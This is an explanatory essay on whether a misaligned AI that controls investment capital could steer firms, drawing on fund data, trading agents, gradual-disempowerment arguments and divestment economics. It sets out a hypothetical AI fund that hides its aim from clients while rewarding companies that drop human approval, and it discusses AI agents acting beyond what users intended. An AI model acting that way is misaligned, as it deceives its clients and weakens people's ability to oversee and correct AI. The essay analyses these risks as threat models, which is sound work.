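# Whether control of investment capital gives a misaligned AI influence over firms

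## What does it mean for an AI to control investment capital, and how much does it control now?

Investment capital is money that people and institutions put into companies, governments or property in the hope of a return. Most of it passes through intermediaries. For example, a teacher pays into a pension, the pension fund hires an investment firm, and someone at the firm decides which companies' shares to buy. Computers have helped with that last decision for decades. Since the early 2010s, some investment firms have let machine-learning systems, which are programs that work out their own rules from data, make the decision or a large part of it. In 2026, private savers also became able to let an AI agent trade in their brokerage accounts.

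Some writers on AI risk think a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could gain power by controlling investment capital. It could try steering, which means using investment decisions to make firms act toward an aim other than the client's return. Whether it succeeded would depend on its influence, the power to change what a firm does. Capital does not always bring influence. A person with ten shares in a car maker has no say over which cars it builds, while a bank that can demand early repayment of the company's loans may be able to change its plans without owning any shares.

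### Shares, loans and other people's money

A share is part-ownership of a company. Its holder has a claim on the profits that remain after the company has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. The holder can usually also vote on matters such as who sits on the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. A lender has a contract that requires the company to pay interest and return the money by a fixed date, but owns no part of the company. A bond is a loan divided into small pieces that investors can sell to one another.

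A fund pools money from many investors to buy shares, bonds or other assets. The fund manager (the term covers both the company that runs the fund and the person who picks the assets) charges a fee. Mutual funds accept money from the public and have tight rules about what they may hold. Hedge funds take money from institutions and wealthy people, face fewer rules, and may borrow to enlarge their bets or bet that prices will fall. An index fund copies a published list of companies, so its manager has very little left to choose. Software that keeps an index fund in line with its list may handle hundreds of billions of dollars without making any decisions. Counting that money as controlled by AI would be misleading, because an AI needs discretion over what to buy if it is to use investments to steer firms.

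Suppose a firm is worth $100 billion, with one billion shares at $100 each, and an AI-run fund also has $100 billion to invest. Each 1 percent of the fund's money then buys 1 percent of the firm at the current price. If the fund spends $1 billion on a stock exchange, it gets ten million existing shares from other investors, who receive the money, and the firm's cash balance does not change. This is the secondary market, where nearly all daily share trading takes place. If the firm instead creates ten million new shares and sells them to the fund, the firm receives the $1 billion and can use it to build a factory. This is the primary market, which also includes new bonds and loans because they bring the firm cash too.

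Whoever controls investment capital can influence a firm in three ways. They can buy or sell its shares, which can move the share price. Executives watch that price because their pay, their jobs and the firm's ability to raise cash may depend on it. Shareholders can also vote to replace directors or reject what the executives propose. Finally, investors can refuse to fund the firm's new projects or attach conditions to the money.

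Who owns the $100 billion also matters. Nearly all professionally managed money is delegated capital, which means it belongs to clients, who can set terms and usually take it back. The contract between client and manager, called the mandate, limits what the manager may buy, in what amounts and at what risk. Withdrawals are called redemptions. If clients of the AI-run fund redeem $40 billion, the fund has to raise that much cash, mostly by selling assets, whatever the AI had planned to do with them. Some clients give up the right to withdraw for a time. Private equity funds, which buy whole companies, commonly keep investors' money for about ten years, but the investors still own it.

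Owned capital is money held by the AI or an entity it controls, so no client can withdraw it. Because courts do not currently treat an AI system as a person that can own things, the money would in practice be held in something like a company whose officers carry out the system's instructions, or a cryptocurrency wallet to which only the system has the key.

### Advising, deciding within limits, deciding alone

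An AI advises when it ranks shares, summarises reports or proposes a trade, and a person then decides. Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund firm in Connecticut, has an automated tool of this kind called "Pocket Analyst". According to *AIA Labs*, the web page of the firm's AI unit, the tool lets the firm's investors finish hours of exploratory research in minutes. The investors then decide what to do with the results.

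An AI decides within human limits when its output becomes a trade that no person picked, but people set the limits and monitor the AI. Bridgewater also runs a fund like this. Basak reported in *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making* (2024) that machine learning would be the primary basis of the fund's decisions, and that people would help manage risk, acquire data and execute trades. Greg Jensen, the co-chief investment officer who runs the fund, told her that investors often asked how he would keep the machine from getting out of control. Bridgewater says it may use AI tools directly for investment decisions once it has determined that the use and its oversight fit its obligations to clients.

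An AI decides alone when no person approves its trades, sets its limits or could step in soon enough to matter. No fund in the studies published so far clearly fits that description. The closest case is a private investor who lets an agent trade without approval, but the investor still chooses how much money to put in and can cut the agent off.

An AI that formally only gives advice can in effect make investment decisions. If a portfolio manager received forty recommendations a day from a model and approved all but one or two, the model would control the portfolio about as much as a system with formal authority to trade, even though the firm's documents would list it as a research aid. It might have more control than such a system, because nobody would have thought to set limits on it.

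Not every automated fund is controlled by AI. For decades Bridgewater has used what it calls an expert system, in which people work out how one economic event leads to another and computers apply those rules consistently. In the newer approach, according to a writer Bridgewater quotes, "humans train the machine that determines the rules." This difference matters for misalignment because rules that come out of training might serve an aim nobody chose. An employee can read a rule that a colleague wrote and ask why it is there, but with trained rules the people in charge may have little to go on besides the system's results and its own account of its reasoning. Bridgewater says it builds its systems to lay out their logic so that people can question it, which would help to the extent that the account is accurate.

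### How much money AI-driven funds hold

*The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) is one of the broadest attempts to measure AI's role in investing. The researchers used a large language model to classify over 116,000 filings that US investment advisers made to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2012 to 2024, based on the role AI played at each adviser. The categories ranged from "AI-Autonomous", where AI directly drives investment decisions, to "AI Risk Disclosure", where the adviser mentions AI only in a warning about risks. An adviser could qualify as "AI-Autonomous" even if people still set limits and monitored the trades, because the label concerns only what produces the decision. The researchers also matched the advisers with job advertisements to measure how actively each was hiring people with AI skills.

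A filing covers a whole advisory firm, which may run many funds. To classify individual funds, the researchers sorted 7,896 US hedge funds in a similar way, using their strategy descriptions in the Hedge Fund Research database. They counted a fund as AI-driven only if its description explicitly named techniques for using AI to build predictive models and generate trading signals.

The AI-driven funds held about $12 billion in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which circulated the paper. Their share of the US hedge fund assets in the database was between about 0.3 and 0.6 percent from 2014 to 2020, then rose steeply from 2021 and was roughly 1.2 to 1.4 percent from 2022 to 2024. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so chatbots probably contributed little to the rise and older kinds of machine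 learning contributed more. AI-driven funds made up about 2.7 percent of the funds in the sample in 2023, which implies that they were on average about half the size of a typical hedge fund. The imaginary $100 billion fund is more than eight times as large as all of them combined.

Most of these funds follow diversified macro strategies, which bet on broad movements in interest rates, currencies, commodities and stock indices, using instruments that are easy to buy and sell. A copper futures contract, for example, gives its holder no vote at any company and brings no company new cash. So only part of the $12 billion, and probably a small part, is in holdings through which an AI could put pressure on a particular firm.

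Good returns would increase the capital that AI controls, and AI-driven funds earned them for a while. Before 2017, these funds beat other hedge funds by about 0.5 percentage points a month, or about 6 percent a year when compounded. At that rate, a fund would double in size relative to its rivals in about twelve years without new clients. The advantage then shrank by an estimated 0.06 points a year, and after 2017 it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Early adopters lost it too, so weaker funds adopting AI later do not explain the decline.

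Chen and colleagues also compared AI-driven funds with "sibling" funds that the same adviser ran without AI. The AI funds outperformed their siblings by about 0.35 points a month, which suggests that the early gains came from the method and not simply from better-run firms. The researchers found no evidence that investors put extra money into funds merely for disclosing AI use. Because the AI funds' results in the later years were also no better than other funds', on this record AI gave managers no special advantage in raising capital in those years. However, the data stop in 2024, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

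In the European Union the share is smaller still. *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), by staff at the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, reports a search of 825,000 regulatory and marketing documents from 44,000 funds for the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". Staff checked the hits by hand to separate funds that use AI from funds that only invest in AI companies, and found 145 that said they used AI, some of which had since closed. The 106 on the market in early 2024 held just over €13 billion, about 0.1 percent of the money in UCITS, the EU's standard type of fund for the public.

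Even within that group, ESMA judged AI to be the main driver of decisions in only about 30 percent of the funds. These were small, with 5 percent of the group's assets, or roughly €650 million. In the others, AI handled preliminary steps or was one method among several. ESMA concedes that this judgement is partly subjective, because fund documents are often vague about how much a person can override. Over the three years to mid-2024, the group's returns did not differ significantly from those of other funds, and clients mostly withdrew more than they invested. These funds are more relevant to influence than their size suggests, because over half of the 145 were equity funds, which hold company shares that normally carry votes.

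ESMA also cites a similar search by Praxmarer and Simon, who found that 103 of 44,582 US mutual funds declared using AI at some stage of the investment process.

Bridgewater's fund has grown since these counts ended. The firm tested the strategy from late 2023 with about $100 million from its main fund and opened it to clients in July 2024 with almost $2 billion. By 1 October 2026 the fund, called AIA Macro, managed over $4.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say*. Reuters' Anirban Sen had put it at $5 billion at the end of 2025, so either the fund has shrunk slightly or the earlier figure was rounded. The fund holds about 4 percent of the roughly $102 billion that Bridgewater manages. It also holds more than a third of the amount Chen and colleagues counted for all AI-driven US hedge funds in 2024, a total made up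 of few funds.

The AI-run fund has done well but has not outperformed the firm's human investors. AIA Macro gained 16.4 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to one of Reuters' unnamed sources, while the flagship Pure Alpha fund, whose human investors work with AI tools, gained 18.4 percent. Nine months at a single firm is too little evidence to settle which invests better, but AIA Macro has not shown the kind of lead that would draw clients' money to it.

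### Agents that trade for private investors

Robinhood, a US brokerage popular with small investors, opened its platform on 27 May 2026 to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks without a person prompting each step. At first the agents could trade only shares, from an account separate from the customer's main one, according to CNA's *Robinhood opens platform to AI agents for trading, credit card purchases*. Customers had to link their own agent. It could then see balances and past orders and could buy and sell by itself, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. The customer received a notification of every trade, could disconnect the agent at any time, and remained liable for whatever it did.

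In late September Robinhood went further and offered ready-made agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a user chose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gave it orders in plain English. An order can be a single trade, such as buying $200 of Ford shares, or a standing instruction to look for opportunities overnight and act on them. Customers can cap how much the agent trades at a time and require it to seek approval before each transaction. Because approval is optional, the customer chooses, perhaps without much thought, whether the AI advises or decides. The brokerages eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents.

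Robinhood has told the press that it had over 150,000 agent accounts by late September, but not how much money is in them. Robinhood (2026) reported about $396 billion in total platform assets at the end of September and 28.7 million funded customers, or just under $14,000 each. If every agent account held that average, the total would be about $2 billion, which is a rough ceiling. The true figure is probably lower because customers give the agent a separate account and not their whole savings, although early users may be richer than most. Roberts also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day, or about 200 per account, which presumably includes requests for data as well as trades.

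FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, listed AI agents as a new area of risk in its 2026 supervisory report. Its concerns included agents that act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, and poorly designed reward functions (the scores by which a system learns what counts as success) that push agents toward decisions harmful to investors or markets. The last concern is a small-scale example of misalignment. Robinhood warns in its risk notice that AI-driven strategies can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time."

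### Money that the counts leave out

Both studies of funds depend on what managers choose to write down. A hedge fund whose strategy description omits AI does not count as AI-driven, however much its trades depend on AI, and a trading firm that invests only its own money has no clients to describe a strategy to. The studies can also overcount, because some managers exaggerate their use of AI to attract business. In March 2024 the SEC charged two advisers with making false statements about their use of AI. ESMA looked for the same practice in the EU and thought it was limited.

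The studies also provide little evidence about AI's role in supplying new money to firms. ESMA's documents come mostly from UCITS, which buy readily tradable securities. ESMA acknowledges that its coverage of alternative funds, which include private equity and private lending, is thin. Chen and colleagues measured assets in hedge funds. Neither study covers banks, so neither can show how often AI systems help decide which firms get loans.

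A larger gap is that the counts leave out people who follow a chatbot's advice, such as a fund manager who asks a language model which of two banks to buy and buys the one it names. According to ESMA, fund companies largely leave AI out of their documents when they use it only for intermediate steps. Just one fund in its sample mentioned generative AI, the kind that writes text, and only in a marketing leaflet. Yet in survey results that ESMA cites, 54 percent of asset managers worldwide used AI in their strategies or research, and another 37 percent planned to. Only 14 percent regarded it as a key part of the process, and most of the use appeared to inform decisions without determining them. The counts also miss private investors who ask ChatGPT about a share and then place the order by hand, because every statistic treats them as human investors.

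AI models could direct far more money through managers who follow their advice than through funds that declare their use of AI. UCITS alone held €10.8 trillion at the end of 2023. If the managers of 1 percent of that money did whatever a model suggested, the model would in effect direct €108 billion. That is about eight times what ESMA found in funds that declare their use of AI, and slightly more than the imaginary fund has to invest. The 1 percent is only an illustration. A real estimate would need records of how often managers ask a model for advice and how often they overrule it, which neither study collected.

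## Why might control of capital let an AI steer the economy?

AI-driven funds hold too little money today to move an economy, so the writers who worry about them have in mind a future in which machines allocate most investment. Scott Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes one. It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but nearly everyone involved wants the profit for the sake of something else.

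Alexander then removes the people one group at a time. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them and a program runs the company. Shareholders who care about profit would approve each change. Then an algorithm-run venture capital fund, which buys stakes in young companies, replaces the human shareholders. The batteries now power trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If this happened everywhere, algorithm-run banks would lend to algorithm-run companies that sold only to one another. Economic statistics would show healthy growth even though no one benefited from it.

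Alexander also suggests that clients might choose such funds because hedge fund managers charge a great deal, and a fund with no managers to pay could return more even if its investments were no better than its rivals'. He calls all this speculative and does not expect it to happen, because he thinks a superintelligence would probably transform the world before people had time to build an economy around it.

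*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that today's economy serves people because firms need them as workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence over what firms make. AI systems would also take over decisions about where businesses invest, whom they hire and which suppliers they use. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that did not, so companies would be under pressure to hand over decisions even if no AI sought power.

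Much of the argument is about wages, and control of capital is only one part of it. While people still earn and spend, any investor, human or AI, who funds companies that nobody wants to buy from will lose money. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, but have less and less say over what the economy does. In the harsher outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

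Neither account explains why the money would end up with a few systems. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) offer an explanation in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. At present, an investor can profit by inferring something from public information that others have missed. If everyone has an AI that can do this, the advantage goes to whoever has the most money to act on what everyone knows. Large pools of capital would then earn higher returns than small ones, so investors would combine their money and the pools would grow further. Vincent and colleagues write that the market "could eventually discover" that the most profitable choice is to hand these pools to a few human or AI agents with very wide powers. They call the extreme case a "capital singularity".

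They give no data for this, and they acknowledge that researchers have not settled when large hedge funds outperform small ones. A known drawback of size is that a fund buying a hundred times as many shares tends to push up the price it pays, and better analysis does not obviously prevent this. Their reasoning would also apply equally to a handful of human billionaires.

### The argument step by step

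Together, these sources suggest an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems that allocate capital earn more for their clients, after fees, than people who do the same job.
2. Investors move their money to whoever earns more, so AI systems come to allocate a large share of it.
3. The allocation of capital affects which firms grow and what those firms do.
4. The people who own the money cannot tell that it is serving another aim, or they can tell and do not object.
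5. Therefore, the aims of the AI systems shape the economy.

Suppose an AI runs a $100 billion investment fund and favours companies that let AI agents act without human approval. The fund beats its rivals for several years, and new clients triple its size. It lends to the companies it favours at 5 percent, while similar companies that require human approval pay 7 percent elsewhere. The favoured companies expand faster, and some of the others drop their approval rules to get the cheaper loans. The fund's clients see good results and never ask why it prefers those companies.

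Premises 1 to 3 are empirical claims about finance, so they can be tested against records of returns, money moving between funds, and company behaviour. Premise 4 is only partly about finance. It depends on how closely clients watch their managers, but also on whether an AI could hide its aims and what people would tolerate.

Returns so far give the argument little support. AI-driven hedge funds had an early lead of about 6 percent a year, but it faded after 2017. Even if it had lasted, they would need more than seventy years to grow from just over 1 percent of hedge fund assets to half through returns alone. For AI to allocate a large share of capital within a few decades, it would have to outperform by much more, or clients would have to move a lot of money into AI-driven funds. Up to 2024, there was no sign that clients moved money into a fund merely because it disclosed its use of AI.

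*The Market Singularity*, a forum post, models AI systems that gain power mostly by increasing their capital. It suggests using real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) to judge how fast this shift would happen. If real rates never rose above 50 percent a year, the shift might take decades. But high rates would enrich everyone who holds capital, including people. An AI's share of total capital would rise only if it earned a higher return than other investors or spent a smaller share of its earnings.

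Investment can help a firm grow without changing what the firm does. A car maker, for example, might use the money to expand but keep building the same cars. The argument that an AI could steer the economy by controlling capital therefore holds only if capital changes what firms do, or at least makes the firms that already do what the AI wants grow at the expense of others.

There is some evidence that people have poor oversight of what AI managers do. The US Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Hedge Fund Use of AI Report* (2024) found that hedge funds and regulators describe AI systems in unclear and inconsistent terms. This makes it hard to know which systems are in use, and it may complicate audits of how people review their output. A regulator who does not know which funds use AI would struggle to notice a misaligned system. However, the finding concerns how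 AI systems are described, and it does not show that an AI could hide an aim from the people who work with it every day.

### Steering on purpose and drifting

The argument has a deliberate version and a drift version. In the deliberate version, one AI system, perhaps running as many copies, picks investments to advance its own aim. This requires all four premises to hold for that particular system. If two hundred unrelated AI systems with different aims each controlled a small part of the world's capital, none could do much alone. Secrecy also matters, because clients who learned of the aim would have an obvious reason to withdraw their money.

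Clients choose the AI for its returns, and it will also usually lose some of those returns when it deliberately invests for its own purposes. If it could earn 2 percentage points a year more than its rivals on $100 billion, it could give up about $2 billion a year before its results fell to theirs. That is very little money for changing an economy, though it is a lot for changing one company.

In the drift version, each AI tries to earn a return, much as its clients asked, and the economy still moves away from what people want without anyone steering it. AI systems as a group still have to gain control of the capital, and how they allocate it still has to shape firms, but no single system needs a large share or has to hide anything. People could watch this happen and go along with it because any investor who held back would earn less. This version also requires a wide gap between what makes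 money and what is good for people.

In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, said he expects investors to eventually stop funding people's education because fully automated alternatives will pay better. This would not require any AI to be hostile to universities.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests why firms might not check what their AI systems do. A firm that skips the checks keeps the savings, while other people bear much of the harm from a catastrophic failure. Skipping them can therefore be rational for each firm even when it is bad for everyone. In the paper's model, three forces can prevent the slide into what it calls a "Hollow Economy".

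Alexander asked whether drift could leave people out of the economy altogether. He imagined one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses the robots to produce steel. The two could sell to each other forever, whether or not any person wanted steel or robots. He thought such a loop would arise only by accident, because the first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one.

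### Would human owners keep control?

Alexander raised another objection to his own scenario. A rich donor might set up an automated charity to fund mathematics research permanently, but if it held 0.1 percent of the money, it would have about 0.1 percent of the influence. This objection is good for capital an AI owns but weaker for capital delegated to it, because an AI that invests other people's savings may direct far more than it owns.

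His other point is that people remain the "stockholders of last resort". A fund may own a company that owns another company, but the chain eventually leads back to a person who put in the money. Alexander was unsure of this. He worried that if each layer departs slightly from the intentions of the layer below it, a company a hundred layers away from any person could be doing something very different from what that person wants. If each layer preserved 99 percent of the previous layer's intentions and the errors never cancelled out, about 37 percent would remain after a hundred layers. A teacher whose pension fund hires an investment firm that buys a company's shares is only three steps from the company, and at the same rate 97 percent would remain. So the worry depends on AI making ownership chains much longer, or on each step losing much more than 1 percent.

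The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that people would lose economic power if AI were aligned, meaning that it did what its owners wanted. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people may stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them as venture capitalists do now. Competition might push owners to let AI make all the decisions without consulting them, but he sees no reason it would push them to let AI keep the money. If AI systems did earn wages, they could be copied so cheaply that competition might drive those wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, and governments could tax anything above that. He expects wealth to become concentrated among a few people, which would be bad for most people but would not put AI in charge.

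Davidson makes an exception for sabotage by misaligned AI, so his reply mostly addresses the drift version of the argument and doesn't rebut the deliberate version. He thinks drift is most plausible when AI is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. He doubts that this state would last, because people could have millions of AI researchers work on fixing the misalignment. But he found the best case he could build for drift more convincing than he had expected. In that scenario, people have to use AI systems that take more than 99 percent of the value for their own purposes, because anyone who refuses falls behind.

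Kulveit argued in reply to Davidson that legal ownership can become a formality. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say over how much it collects or where the money goes. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to him. The history supports Kulveit's point that owners can lose control and keep their titles, but not the idea that they would fail to notice.

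People could also keep full control of their investments and still end up with a shrinking share of the economy. Duvenaud's example is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kulveit thinks that during radical technological change, it would be difficult to avoid this by buying an index fund to own a little of everything. An index fund holds companies already in its index, while much of the growth may come from new companies that have not gone public.

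How much this matters depends on how much of the new wealth goes to entities that AI systems own. Suppose people own all capital at first and the total keeps doubling. With each doubling, a fixed share of the new wealth from human-owned capital goes to AI-owned entities, which keep all of their own growth. If that share is 1 percent, people still own about 95 percent of all capital after ten doublings, when the total is roughly a thousand times what it was. If the share is 10 percent, they own about 60 percent, and if it is half, they own less than 6 percent. Even then, people would be nearly sixty times as rich as when they started, so someone could be delighted with their investments while losing influence over the economy. There is little evidence on how large the share would be because AI systems cannot legally own property today.

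*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that owners of capital will gain power. It expects money and prices to persist unless one AI plans the whole economy. It also argues that it is hard to buy talent with money today, but that anyone with enough money could buy it if AI supplied it. That is reassuring for people who own capital and direct it themselves. If they let a misaligned AI direct it, the AI can also do more with their money.

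Owners who dislike the results could tell their AI to invest differently or replace it. Davidson thinks people would have time to respond because the problem would develop gradually, and he is puzzled that they would never manage to coordinate if no AI was working against them. But one investor's decision may achieve little. If an owner tells her AI to avoid companies that have cut out human oversight, and those companies are the most profitable, other investors will buy the shares she sells, so her control over her own money won't change what the companies do.

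For that reason, some of the replies rely on governments. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, considers the objection that AI-run corporations could come to control much of the economy. It answers that people will still be able to vote, choose their representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. If they are right, regulation would be easiest to pass early, when AI-run companies are still small and voters have seen little harm from them.

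## Can buying and selling shares change what a firm does?

An AI that manages a fund can buy and sell a company's shares without the company's cooperation. These trades change what the company does only if they move the share price lastingly, even though other investors can trade the other way, and if the company's managers act differently because of the new price.

If the imaginary fund with $100 billion buys 2 percent of the firm worth $100 billion, it spends about $2 billion in the secondary market, so none of the money reaches the firm. Current shareholders are content to hold their shares at $100, so the fund has to offer more to get them to sell. How much more depends on the price multiplier, which is the percentage rise in a share's price when investors buy 1 percent of the firm's shares. With a multiplier of 1, the price rises by 2 percent to $102.

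A higher price lowers the firm's cost of capital, the return that investors require from it. Suppose the firm pays a yearly dividend of $4 a share, and investors expect the dividend to grow by 4 percent a year. At a price of $100, the dividend yield (the dividend divided by the price) is 4 percent, so shareholders can expect a total return of about 8 percent a year, the yield plus the growth. At $102, the yield is 3.92 percent. The cost of capital falls by 0.08 percentage points, or 8 basis points, for as long as the price stays at $102.

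This is a small change. Managers who use the cost of capital as the minimum return for new projects would have required a $1 billion factory to earn $80 million a year, and would now require $79.2 million. The fund's purchase would change their decision only if they expected the factory to earn between those two amounts.

### What the standard theory predicts

Some investors already try to change companies through divestment, which means selling shares in firms they consider harmful. They hope that a lower share price will raise those firms' cost of capital and slow their growth. The sale takes no cash from the firm, unlike a bank's decision to stop lending to coal companies.

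Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, worked out how much divestment should matter. Their model has two groups of investors. One group refuses to hold shares in "dirty" firms, so the other has to hold all of them. The second group cares only about risk and return, and it will take the extra dirty shares once the price has fallen enough to make up for the added risk. The cost of capital of dirty firms then rises, relative to that of "clean" firms, by approximately

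market risk premium × D × γ / (1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

The market risk premium is the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, historically about 6 percent. D is the fraction of the stock market's value that comes from dirty firms. γ is the fraction of wealth that belongs to investors who refuse to hold dirty firms' shares. ρ is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares, which is 1 if the two always rise and fall together.

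The formula gives such small answers mainly because the correlation between dirty and clean shares is high. If it were exactly 1, the two would be interchangeable to investors who cared only about risk and return, and those investors would swap one for the other at the slightest discount. In slides for a 2023 talk on the paper, Berk and van Binsbergen put the correlation at 0.93, using five years of returns. They set D at 27 percent and γ at 2 percent, the share of mutual fund money in socially conscious funds. Divestment then raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, so the $1 billion factory would have to earn an extra $44,000 a year.

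The effect stays small under other reasonable inputs. Industry groups give the highest estimates of γ, around 33 percent, which yields an effect of only about 10.6 basis points. With γ at 2 percent, defining "dirty" as a share that no socially conscious mutual fund holds lowers the correlation to 0.8 and gives an effect of 0.79 basis points.

Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2024), in *Sustainable Investing*, got almost the same answer, 0.49 basis points, using the original inputs in a different model. They warn against concluding that divestment never works. Their model gives 24 basis points, nearly fifty times as much, if half of all investors divest. The effect grows faster than the number of divesting investors because fewer investors are left to hold the unwanted shares, and each has to hold more of them.

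In a 2021 draft of their paper, Berk and van Binsbergen claimed that investors with over 80 percent of all investable wealth would have to divest to change the cost of capital by more than one percentage point. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) quotes the sentence. In their 2025 summary of the article for the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Berk and van Binsbergen repeat the 80 percent figure, but only for "a significant effect" of unspecified size. The original claim still follows from the formula, which gives about 82 percent for a one-point change with the inputs from the 2023 slides.

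### A test with index funds

Berk and van Binsbergen also looked for the effect in share prices. Vanguard runs the largest social index fund, which tracks an index of US companies that meet certain social and environmental standards. The fund has to buy a company's shares when the company joins the index and sell them when it leaves. Berk and van Binsbergen found that joining raised a company's share price by about 0.24 percent, which they could not distinguish from zero. They convert a price change into a change in the cost of capital by dividing it by the share's duration, roughly the average number of years an investor waits for the share's payments. A share with a dividend yield of 4 percent has a duration of about 25 years, so a rise of 0.24 percent would lower its cost of capital by about 1 basis point.

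This test provides little evidence about larger purchases. The Vanguard fund held about $12 billion in 2021, when the stock market was worth about $50 trillion, so it owned roughly 0.03 percent of each company in its index. Even with a price multiplier of 2.5, buying that many shares would raise the price by less than 0.1 percent, which is too little to notice among a share's normal price changes over three months. Other funds may have bought the same companies for the same reason, so the total buying was probably larger. But the imaginary AI fund buys 2 percent of a firm, about sixty times the Vanguard fund's stake.

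### Why prices may move more than the theory predicts

The formula's tiny discount is enough only if many investors are ready to swap one share for another, and in practice many are not free to do so. A pension fund with a mandate to keep 60 percent of its money in shares, for example, will not move everything into bonds when shares look expensive. When buyers and sellers react weakly to price, which economists call inelastic demand, a purchase has to raise the price a lot before anyone sells.

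*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2020) estimates that investing $1 in the US stock market raises its total value by about $5, and attributes this to mandates like the pension fund's. The figure applies to money that enters the market as a whole, for example when investors sell bonds to buy shares. It shouldn't be used for the AI fund's purchase, because a fund that sells one company's shares to buy another's adds no money to the market, and investors find it easier to replace one company's shares with another's than to replace all their shares with bonds.

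For single companies, researchers can use a method from Ralph Koijen and Motohiro Yogo's *A Demand System Approach to Asset Pricing* (2019). Large US institutions have to report their shareholdings every quarter, so researchers can compare each institution's holdings with share prices. That comparison alone would mislead, because enthusiasm for a company raises both its share price and the amount investors want to hold. The method therefore uses price differences that come from investors' mandates, which limit the shares they can hold. Shares that are open to more large investors attract more money and so have higher prices, and the method measures how much less of them each investor holds as a result.

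Paul Huebner, using an extended version of the method, estimates the elasticity for a single company at about 0.4, meaning that investors want to hold 0.4 percent fewer shares if the price rises by 1 percent. The price multiplier is 1 divided by the elasticity, or about 2.5. In *The Rise of Passive Investing*, Huebner (2024) also finds that buying 1 percent of Apple moves its price more than buying 1 percent of a small company does, because investors are reluctant to change a holding that makes up a large part of their portfolio. An AI buying shares in a very large firm would therefore get a bigger percentage price rise for each percent it bought, though each percent would cost far more.

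One weakness of the method is that researchers usually cannot see the mandates, so they assume that an institution may buy only what it has held at some point in the past three years. But a fund may have avoided a company because it expected the company to do badly, and researchers would then wrongly conclude that the fund's mandate ruled the company out.

Bond prices are another kind of evidence that investors do not eliminate every price difference. Since 2020 the German government has issued green bonds together with ordinary "twins" that pay the same amounts on the same dates. An investor who cared only about money should want whichever is cheaper. But Pastor and colleagues found that the green bond has always traded at a higher price, and so a lower yield, and that the gap roughly tripled between September 2020 and November 2021. The evidence for other bonds is mixed. One study of US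 municipal bonds found no difference between green bonds and ordinary ones, while another study found that green municipal and corporate bonds paid 5 to 9 basis points less.

In their own earlier work, Pastor and colleagues estimated that the expected return on green firms' shares is 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points a year lower than on brown firms' shares. That gap is more than a hundred times the 0.44 basis points the formula predicts, but some of it probably isn't due to investors' tastes. Green shares tend to do well when news about the climate is bad, so people may accept a lower return on them as a kind of insurance.

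### How far competitors push back

A price that is too high gives other investors a chance to profit. If the AI fund has pushed a share worth $100 up to $102, a hedge fund can borrow shares, sell them at $102 and buy them back when the price returns to $100. If enough investors did this, the price would quickly fall back and the AI would have gained nothing.

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) why this often fails. The hedge fund manages other people's money. Suppose the AI fund keeps buying and the price reaches $104 before it falls. The hedge fund has lost about 2 percent on its bet, although it was right about what the share is worth. Its clients may then withdraw their money, which forces the hedge fund to buy shares to return the ones it borrowed and pushes the price up further. So the investors who correct prices can have the least money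 when prices are most wrong.

*How Competitive Is the Stock Market* (Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche, 2025) measures how strongly investors respond to one another. It uses US institutions' reported holdings from 2001 to 2020 to compare how the same investor behaves toward shares with different co-owners. The study found that an investor reacts more strongly to prices when the other owners react weakly. So when some investors stop looking for bargains, others look harder, but this makes up for only about two-thirds of the original change. The common view is that it makes up for all of it, leaving prices unaffected.

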